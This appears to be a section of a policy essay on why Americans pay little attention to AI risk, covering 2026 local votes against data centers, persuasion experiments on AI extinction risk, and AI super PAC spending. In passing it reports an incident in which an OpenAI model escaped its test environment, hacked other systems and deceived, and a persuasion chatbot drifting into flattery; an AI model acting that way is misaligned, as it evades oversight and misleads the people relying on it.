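Most Americans say AI worries them, but few rank it as their top concern. On the incentive view, this should change when AI affects their own bills, land or jobs, even though these losses are tiny compared with extinction. Disputes over data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI, offer a way to test this. A family can do far more about a data center at the end of its street than about human extinction, so it gains more from reading about the data center.

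### Opinion and votes on data centers

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, 48 percent of them strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned data centers' use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and about as many mentioned higher bills or other costs. Fewer objected to AI itself. According to GovTech, 12 percent worried about AI taking people's jobs.

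EconoTimes reports that in an October Gallup poll, 30 percent of registered voters said data center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but 1430 KASI's *Survey* (2026) describes a poll of five battleground states in which data centers were not a major priority. National figures are a poor test of the incentive view, because voters with no data center planned nearby have little reason to put the subject first.

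Local votes are a better test. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and that 40 of the results went against the industry. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and the rest were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and that 77 percent of voters sided against data centers. Opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and pollution.

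Some of the measures were much stronger than others. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, prohibited data centers and removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion project by Meta (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent voted no, but the vote was only advisory. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where about 75 percent of voters rejected limits on large industrial developments (Political Wire, 2026, *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers*).

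### How people in Janesville learned

General Motors stopped production in Janesville, Wisconsin, in 2008 and left a contaminated site of about 250 acres. A Colorado developer, Viridian, later offered to clean it up and build an $8 billion data center campus there. Supporters hoped the campus would bring property taxes for schools and at least 13,000 construction jobs, according to Solman and Buhre in *Janesville, once a symbol of the Great Recession, becomes AI data center battleground*.

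The city had begun discussing a data center with Viridian privately in mid-2024, a year before it owned the whole site. Residents learned this from the city's emails, which a neighborhood group called SNOW Janesville obtained in May 2026 and passed to the local newspaper. The group had waited seven months for them and threatened legal action, according to WNA News' *City of Janesville defends data center discussions about GM plant site* (2026). The city replied that it had only answered preliminary inquiries and had not been negotiating.

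Residents also had easier ways to learn. The city published a page of information, and after a council meeting in October 2025 it posted a "fact or fiction" list disputing some of the residents' claims. Plutchak (2025) reports in *Proposed Wisconsin data center could be a billion dollar project* that speakers at that meeting worried most about electricity rates, water, noise and the lack of long-term jobs. A local radio station asked council candidates what they had learned about data centers and what the public might misunderstand.

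Opponents in Janesville also drew on the experience of other towns. An online petition, *No Janesville Data Center*, cited the costs of data centers elsewhere. Prescott Balch, a retired bank executive, had helped persuade Microsoft to abandon a project in Caledonia, also in Wisconsin. He worked through the figures for many projects and concluded that towns would gain much less than developers promised. Solman and Buhre say his doubts resonated in Janesville.

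The council approved a letter of intent with Viridian in November 2025 despite the objections. Opponents then petitioned for a measure requiring voters to approve any development on the site costing more than $450 million. They needed 3,915 signatures, and the city clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia. In the spring, voters elected two opponents of the data center to the council, which ended the agreement. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) reports that the measure passed in November with 62.82 percent of the vote.

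Some of these people must have spent well over twenty hours on the subject, but most residents didn't have to, because once the newspaper had the emails, anyone could read about them in a few minutes. Downs would expect a few people with a real chance of influencing a decision to become experts and everyone else to rely on free information. The campaign is good evidence that organizers learned a lot, but since people can vote yes without having read anything, it is weak evidence that ordinary voters did.

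The city's slowness fits the incentive view less well. Secrecy seems to have made some people in Janesville more determined to learn, although the incentive view predicts that people will learn less when learning is harder. Stephanie Justice of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Schulz that anger at being shut out helped the year's ballot measures pass. Similarly, in WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026), Molly Bryden of the research group Policy Matters Ohio says that communities in Ohio hear "some murmurs" about a project and then start requesting records and searching public documents.

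### Whether a local stake is large enough

Suppose a data center would cost a homeowner $10,000 in higher bills and lost property value. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to give residents a say over large development incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Even if the homeowner had a one in 4,081 chance of deciding a vote of that size, voting correctly would be worth only $2.45 on average. If they value their time at $30 an hour, that covers about five minutes of study.

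This is 245 times the one cent that a selfish American gains by studying extinction, but still far below the 600 dollars that twenty hours of study costs. To recover that much, a selfish homeowner would have to change the project's chance of going ahead by 6 percentage points. A leading organizer might manage it, but an ordinary voter has far less influence. In Janesville, anyone who collected 13 of the certified signatures decided whether the measure reached the ballot, if nobody else would have collected them.

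Self-interest can therefore explain why a few people study a local project closely, but not why so many give up their time. *Hundreds of Western Wisconsin Residents Gather to Reject Data Centers* (Redman, 2026) describes hundreds of people spending a Saturday in Eau Claire learning to organize against data centers. Some may have expected to become organizers. Others presumably cared about their neighbors, enjoyed the company or were angry.

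People have a better chance of deciding a local issue than a global one, but fewer people benefit from the result. As in Barnett's argument about voting, the second effect can offset the first, so caring about neighbors doesn't by itself explain why people would choose the local issue. But most people care more about their neighbors than about distant strangers, which gives them a further reason to study the data center first.

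### Visibility, copying and influence

Gallup's results also cast doubt on money as the main reason for opposition. If people mostly feared higher bills, those who worry about the cost and supply of energy should be much more opposed than those who don't, but the difference was only 8 percentage points (73 percent against 65). The difference was 26 points (78 percent against 52) between people who worry about the quality of the environment and people who don't. Gallup found no meaningful difference by income either, although a higher electricity bill hurts poor households more.

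Most of these people were judging a data center that nobody had proposed to build near them. Caplan would expect them to answer according to their general attitudes, since a mistake wouldn't affect them. The same people might consider their bills more carefully if a developer proposed to build one nearby.

Data centers are also easier to picture than a machine that escapes control. A resident can stand outside one and listen to it, or read about a town that already has one. Psychologists who emphasize availability, or how easily examples come to mind, would expect this to attract attention even from people with little to lose. The ease of imagining a catastrophe can't be the whole explanation, because Americans are more willing to live near a nuclear reactor than near a data center, even though reactors have caused famous disasters. But recent news about data centers may have made their smaller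 harms easier to recall.

People may also be copying other towns. Port Washington voted seven months before the November measures, and each later campaign could point to places that had already said no. Copying can be sensible, because a neighboring town's electricity rates are evidence about what will happen locally. Copying would also help explain why so many communities with different stakes reached the same conclusion.

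The size of the electorate seems to matter less to how people vote. In August, 87 percent of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, rejected data centers in an advisory vote, a larger majority than in Janesville's binding vote. However, voting no takes no more effort in an advisory vote than in a binding one. The amount of influence voters have might still affect how much they read beforehand, but the results don't measure that.

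In Texas, data centers were an issue in statewide races, where a single vote counts for very little. Stanciuc reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of construction. Abbott had already told regulators in September to halt permits, so the issue affected policy before anyone voted. Some of the anger was about fairness. Matthew Rodriguez, an activist in El Paso, told Ruddock for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that people saw officials close schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. Many issues affect a governor's race, so we can't tell from Hinojosa's victory how many votes data centers changed.

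To separate these explanations, researchers could compare households that differ in only one respect.

| Households to compare | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors with different electric utilities, only one of which raises its rates to serve the data center | The view, the noise and the right to vote | Private stake |
| Households on either side of a city boundary, equally close to the site | The view, the noise and the bills | Influence, because only one side can vote |
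| Customers of one utility in the same city, some who pass the site every day and others who never see it | The bills and the right to vote | Visibility |

Studies should test what people know about a project, such as how much water it would use or how much tax it would pay, because someone can oppose it without knowing either. On the incentive view, higher bills should mainly prompt people who can affect the decision to learn more. If people just outside the voting boundary knew as much as those inside it, visibility or anger would be a better explanation than influence. Even if the incentive view is right, the difference might be small, since people without a vote can still speak at meetings and lobby officials.

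### Fear of losing a job

Many more people have a job they could lose than live next to a data center. Saad reported in September that 27 percent of workers told Gallup they feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete. These workers also have a stronger private reason to learn about AI than any homeowner in Port Washington, because they can act on what they learn without persuading other voters.

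Suppose losing a job would cost a worker $30,000. Twenty hours of study would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points, perhaps by teaching the worker a skill or persuading them to change employers in time. That is difficult but realistic. A selfish person would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 17,000 on their own to get the same return from studying it.

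Gallup's figure measures fear, so it can't show whether frightened workers learn anything. Fear might also result from learning, because people who use AI at work find out what it can do. And some workers may avoid the subject. Those who believe nothing will save their job are in a similar position to the people who decline a test for Huntington's disease.

Most of what a worried worker could usefully learn has little to do with extinction. The main overlap is how fast AI will improve. A 20-year-old considering five years of accountancy training needs to know what AI will be able to do by the time they qualify. That forecast is also relevant to how soon people might lose control of AI. An accountant who plans to retire next year has much less use for the forecast.

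Researchers could follow workers of similar age and education for several years, testing what they know about AI's abilities and its dangers. If fear leads to learning, workers who become afraid one year should know more the next. The tests would also show whether they learn only about AI in their own occupation or also about its wider risks.

### Whether local opposition leads to the larger risk

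Some people expect anger about data centers to spread to AI itself. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Jael Holzman, who covers data centers for the climate website Heatmap, told Solman and Buhre that AI's effects on jobs and on how people see the world make people "especially riled up" about these projects. Campaigns against data centers have also taught people to obtain public records, collect signatures and win council seats. They could use these skills and their contacts to press for AI safety with much less effort than starting from nothing.

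But many opponents object to the terms of a project, not to what the computers will do. Balch made a good living using data centers and says it would be hypocritical to want construction to stop now that he has retired. A developer could satisfy someone like him by paying for its own power and guaranteeing the tax revenue, but neither would make AI safer. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, none of which would address losing control of AI.

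A town can also protect itself without reducing the global risk. WCLO's *Your Talk Show special addendum* (2026), which questioned the Janesville candidates, raised the possibility that a nearby community such as Beloit would approve a data center if Janesville refused. Janesville would then avoid the noise, but the developer would have the same computing power a few miles away. Local campaigns can succeed partly because they don't have to solve the public-good problem that makes extinction hard to prevent.

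If enough places refuse data centers, companies may struggle to find convenient sites. Opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch report that Solman and Buhre cite. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Restrictions on that scale could slow AI development even if voters were concerned only about water. A slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction only if people used the extra time to make AI safer and companies didn't build in countries with weaker rules instead.

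Local campaigns could also use up time and energy that people might otherwise give to extinction risk. Someone who has voted against a data center may feel they have done their part about AI. Developers sometimes consider several towns before choosing one, so researchers could test this by surveying people in the chosen town and the runner-up before and after the announcement, and offering them free material on both data centers and extinction. If people in the chosen town took more of the extinction material than people in the runner-up, the local dispute would be drawing their attention to extinction risk. If they took less, it would be diverting their attention from it.

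## What happens when people do learn about AI risk

Janesville's organizers learned about tax revenue and electricity rates, which have little to do with losing control of AI. To test what happens when people learn about this larger risk, researchers have had them hear a talk, read an article or use a chatbot, then asked for their views. If people pay little attention to the risk because they don't know about it, learning about it should change their views, the change should last, and some people should act on their new views.

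### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

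Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They matched both sets of answers for 89 people. They took the main question from Grace's survey of AI researchers, but told people to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent.

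Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. If each range is counted as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent and the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change because it can only stay in the same range or jump to another.

| How much people had heard or read before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
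|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their minds most, as we would expect if they had lacked information. But all the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers ended up more worried than the people who knew the subject well. If the event had only filled gaps in their knowledge, we would expect the newcomers to end up closer to the experts. Perhaps an hour was long enough to hear the case for alarm but too short to absorb the replies. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which is very little evidence.

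The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so their reactions are a poor guide to other people's. The matched results also leave out half of the attendees, some of whom may have left early because they were unconvinced.

The poll also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because of the arguments, and others because they had spent an hour among worried people and then answered the same question again in the speaker's own poll. The organizers of a popular talk could separate these effects by assigning tickets by lottery and polling everyone who applied. The applicants would still be unusual, but any difference between those who won a ticket and those who didn't would come from attending.

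Asking people before and after is still better than asking only afterwards. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small trial in which 79 percent of people said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned. At Harvard, only a third gave a higher estimate after an hour than before. The materials and audiences differed, but people may also say out of politeness that something affected them.

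### Paying people to read

Random assignment avoids the problem of who chooses to attend. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid Americans $16.50 each to read about AI and answer questions. They mainly tested whether describing AI as if it were a person changes readers' views, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change views, they randomly assigned 100 participants to a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Ninety-seven passed a reading test and remained in the analysis.

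After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's impact on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculate that the answers about social impact were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed people's views than if it had not. The answers about safety testing were 37 times more likely. The result for loss of human control, the topic closest to extinction, was inconclusive.

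These figures compare the same readers across two surveys, with no control group, so they share a weakness with the Harvard study. The questions about control and safety testing also changed between surveys, and people may have found the later ones easier to agree or disagree with. The question about social impact stayed the same, so that result is more trustworthy. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a control group, and their headlines about extinction still made people take existential harm more seriously.

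Other information has had little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. In March 2024, three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group saw no date. People who saw a date worried slightly more about losing jobs to technology, but their support for retraining programs or a universal basic income hardly changed. Of the three dates, only 2060 raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable.

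This result poses a problem for the incentive view, since a worker has a strong personal reason to care about such a forecast. But a worker who doubted the forecast had no reason to act on it. AI was also far less capable in March 2024 than it is now, so the same dates might have more effect today.

A forecast may also do too little to help people imagine their own lives changing. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants spent six or seven minutes working with an AI to write a story about themselves. Writing the story made distant policy risks feel closer and changed some attitudes to policy. The experiments concerned science funding and satellites, so researchers would have to run similar ones about extinction to learn whether a personal story makes it feel closer too.

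None of these studies of AI risk shows whether the effects lasted, but evidence from other political subjects suggests that they can. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) ran two randomized trials with about 800 Americans each, including one on support for Ukraine, and found that the effects of talking to a chatbot persisted after a month. However, people constantly hear arguments about Ukraine, so they may have been reminded of what they learned more often than they would be about extinction from AI.

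### Which arguments persuade, and whom

People at Harvard heard objections as well as arguments. In an earlier study, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 people read arguments that AI is dangerous, along with counterarguments. On average, they rated every argument, including a control, between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control raised their estimates of the danger most, and the argument from expert opinion did worst.

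That is bad news for campaigns that rely on famous signatures. It also suggests that people defer to specialists less readily than advocates of leaving the subject to specialists assume. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked focus groups of conservatives and liberals to react to messages about AI. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies failed with conservatives. People found a real incident more persuasive, as psychologists who emphasize availability would expect. In that incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception.

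The evidence on newcomers is inconsistent. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) covered about 1,000 of the blog's readers who were only a little familiar with AI risk. Essays on the subject changed their minds no more than those of better-informed readers. This group was much larger than Harvard's 15, but readers of that blog were hardly typical newcomers.

Surveys of specialists don't settle whether learning about AI risk makes people worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. Learning about safety may have made the others more concerned, or they may have been more willing to learn about it because they were already concerned. In Grace's larger survey, researchers who had thought little about the risk gave the same median estimate as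 everyone else.

### From an opinion to a signature

The AI studies above measured what people said, but not what they did afterwards. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) measured both, though for other causes. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition with their name and email address, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. One petition was about the risk of nuclear war, and others were about subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs.

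The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies in the second experiment. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

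Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. If the same is true of AI risk, explaining the danger again to the 73 percent of Americans who already worry about human survival may achieve less than asking them to do something specific.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and these people were already being paid to talk to the chatbot. Voting against a favored party or giving up a career over AI risk would be a far greater sacrifice. The experiments support the view that ignorance isn't the only obstacle to action, but they can't show that a seven-minute conversation would overcome the other obstacles.

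People may also act less readily on extinction than on smaller dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them, while jobs and children were the strongest. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thoughts of death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Another explanation, from the incentive view, is that parents and workers can do something about their own children and jobs.

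### Who learns without being paid

Hou's participants took 38 minutes on average, so they earned about $26 an hour, close to the $30 assumed earlier for an hour of a learner's time. Nearly everyone who received the alarming packet passed the reading test. This fits Gibbons's prediction that people will learn if someone pays them, but it gives little evidence of who would have read the articles without pay.

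Nobody paid the people who came to hear Soares, and 82 percent of them had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about the subject. Free events may therefore do more for people already interested than for those who know nothing. Of the 89 people in the matched results, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates, even though students have the most time to build a career on what they learn. The organizers advertised partly through a bookstore's mailing list, which may explain the mix. Still, much of this audience seems to have come more out of curiosity and for a pleasant evening than out of ambition.

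These motives belong to *U*, the private use or pleasure of knowing, in the earlier condition for one learner. They easily justify an hour in a lecture hall, but are less likely to justify twenty hours of technical reading unless the reader enjoys it or has friends who read the same things. Some people continue because of company. The hundreds who spent a Saturday in Eau Claire had each other's company, and Gowers looked harder at extinction after a colleague invited him onto a panel.

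Duty is easier to see in people who take a public stand. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers of an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and 37 responded. Almost none of them had much hope of a pause, and a large majority didn't foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed it.

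Most signers wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Downs lists the wish to influence other voters or the government as one reason people become informed, and these signers fit it well. Many were also professors and executives who had learned most of what they knew about AI through their jobs. Learning about its dangers therefore took them little extra effort, and a journalist was more likely to listen to them than to a nurse.

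Interviews with experts who agreed to take part don't show why an accountant or a retired teacher might spend weeks studying AI risk. Researchers could ask both people who finish a free course on the subject and people who drop out why they started. If those who finish mostly have a friend in the course or a job in mind, good material alone will attract few others.

### Whether chatbots make learning cheap enough

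A chatbot can answer someone's particular doubt in minutes, without their having to search a book. If their time is worth $30 an hour, a seven-minute conversation costs $3.50, compared with $600 for twenty hours of study. The conversation still isn't worth it for a selfish learner, whose return from all twenty hours was only one cent.

The time saved matters much more for altruists. If seven minutes with a chatbot does a tenth as much good as twenty hours of study, the social return among Americans is $330,000. Someone then breaks even if they would pay about $100 to save a stranger's life, down from $1,800.

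Direct evidence on such chatbots is thin. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) describes one built to explain why AI might kill everyone. Twenty-four users rated how far it had changed their minds on a scale that ran up to 10. The median was 5 and the average was 4.46. One person who answered zero had already been convinced. A commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* pointed out that even a perfect score doesn't prove that someone has changed their mind or will act differently. There was no control group, and users who disliked the chatbot may have left without rating it.

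Larger studies on other political topics suggest that a conversation may not teach much more than an article. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that talking with an AI persuaded people little more than reading a single generic message. In Walter's trials, chatbots did about as well as written text, though people enjoyed them more. Enjoyment could matter more than persuasiveness if it gets people to start, because it raises *U*, while the shorter time means people give up less to learn.

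A chatbot can also make it easy to be persuaded without making it easy to learn. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners tested 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. Arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, as LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports. Samin's chatbot is built to argue one side, and its makers admit in the comments on *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* that it sometimes drifts into flattery in long conversations. Users who want an accurate view would still have to check what it tells them, and many Americans already find such checking hard.

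Getting people to open the chatbot at all may be the larger obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they suspect that reaching people is now harder than persuading them. People won't ask a chatbot about an argument they have never heard of.

Researchers could test how much the time required deters people from learning about AI risk by offering them free material and randomly varying how long they say it will take. If far more people accept five minutes than five hours, shorter explanations should at least get more people to start. If hardly anyone accepts either, time is not the main obstacle.

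### Changing an opinion without changing a priority

At Harvard, agreement with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. But the statement places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without giving anything else lower priority. Overall agreement also started so high that it had little room to rise.

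More information about the danger may not persuade people who reject that statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes an older survey in which 26 percent of Americans disagreed with it. The most common reason, given by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and many mentioned climate change. Someone can hold this view and still believe that the danger from AI is real, so a campaigner would have to argue that AI deserves money or attention that now goes to the climate.

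Many people can also be aware of AI risk without making it a priority. When the Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, 34% now include AI without being prompted. But when Pew asked voters what candidates should discuss, hardly any named AI.

Coleman and colleagues trained people to weigh probability against harm, but that didn't change their priorities either. People may need a reason to believe that action would work, or a candidate who proposes some, before their priorities change. Some goals may not require that change. In the focus groups run by Engagious, support for safety rules didn't depend on worry about catastrophe, so a politician could win approval for a law without first convincing anyone that AI might end humanity.

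To test whether learning about AI risk changes people's priorities and what they are willing to do, researchers could randomly assign them to read a balanced account of AI risk or something unrelated, then contact them a month later under another pretext. The researchers would ask them to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, and to divide 20 real dollars among charities, including one working on AI safety. If the people who read about AI risk were more worried than the others but named the same problems and divided the money the same way, more information would be unlikely to turn concern into votes. If they gave more to AI safety without naming AI as the top problem, the information would have changed what they were willing to do, and pollsters who ask only about elections would miss that change.

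## How AI policy is made when few voters follow it, and proposals to change that

When most voters don't follow an issue, the people who do have more say over it. For AI, these include executives, investors, campaigners, and a small number of legislators and their staff. The economist Mancur Olson tried to explain in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* why a few people like these organize when millions of others with an interest in the result do not.

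### Why small groups organize

Olson pointed out that when a lobby wins a favorable law, everyone the law favors benefits, including those who gave the lobby nothing. Lobbying is therefore a public good for the group, and each member would prefer the others to pay for it. Many political scientists had previously assumed that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it.

Let *V* be what a campaign is worth to the whole group, *C* its cost, and *F* the share of the benefit that goes to one member. That member will pay for the entire campaign alone if

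*F* × *V* > *C*

Somebody often meets this condition in a small group, or in one with a few very large members, but hardly anyone comes close in a group of millions. Olson called such large groups "latent", because their members have a common interest but no reason to act on it.

Suppose a federal rule would be worth $10 billion to the AI industry and cost the public $33 billion, or $100 per American. If a $25 million campaign raised the rule's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, the campaign would be worth $200 million to the industry. A company that gets a fifth of this benefit could expect $40 million, so it would pay for the campaign by itself. An equally effective campaign against the rule would be worth $660 million to the public but only $2 to each American, so it may not be funded, even though the public has over three times as much at stake as the industry.

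Olson also expected the largest members of a group to pay most of its costs while smaller members benefit without contributing. The largest political donors in AI fit this description well.

### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came through two networks.

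Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Their $75 million is almost as much as both networks spent on all 68 seats. Many smaller AI companies that didn't pay for the campaign would also benefit from lighter rules.

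The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

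Olson's theory explains Public First less well, because safety rules would cost Anthropic money too. The company might gain if the rules burdened its rivals more, or its leaders may believe the danger justifies the cost. Either way, people in the AI industry are paying for much of the campaigning on both sides.

| Race | Main spending on AI's behalf or for safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
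| Same race | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group favoring data centers: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Same race | Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Singer lost |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
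| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

These figures are from Sataua. For the New York race, Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks together.

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future helped to keep him out of Congress, although Public First, which backed him, spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat may not have set back the policy Public First supports.

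The networks became more cautious after that. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and fear AI. In South Carolina, the money itself became an issue when Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

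Much of the remaining money went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains this tactic with figures for Fairshake, a network that represents the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Supporting likely winners rewards friendly politicians and gives the network an impressive record. White thinks these groups are powerful largely because legislators fear them, so defeats in close races could weaken them in Congress too.

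The election results alone don't show how much the money achieved. Graham and Flint were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centers helped Democrats. Both candidates might have lost by more without the spending. A legislator may also have dropped a safety bill after seeing what happened to Bores, which no election result would show. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

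Organized groups probably have the greatest advantage on questions that voters ignore. The South Carolina case suggests that the same money can hurt a candidate once voters care about the subject, as they did about data centers in that month's local ballot measures. Few voters have strong feelings about technical matters such as how companies should test a model before release, so lobbyists may have more influence there.

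### What Congress had done by December 2026

In spring 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 93 percent, followed by the economy with 74 percent. Only 6 percent chose AI or data centers, with little difference between Democratic staff (7 percent) and Republican staff (5 percent).

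The staff judged voters fairly accurately, since few voters named AI when pollsters asked for their main concern. Some of the 14 percent of staff who chose energy may have been thinking of data centers' electricity use. But an aide who expects an AI bill to win over no voters has good reason to spend the week on a bill about prices.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

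Pressure on Congress to act on AI rose sharply in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026). By the end of the month, however, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, News From The States, 2026).

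In December, bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI, but it had passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

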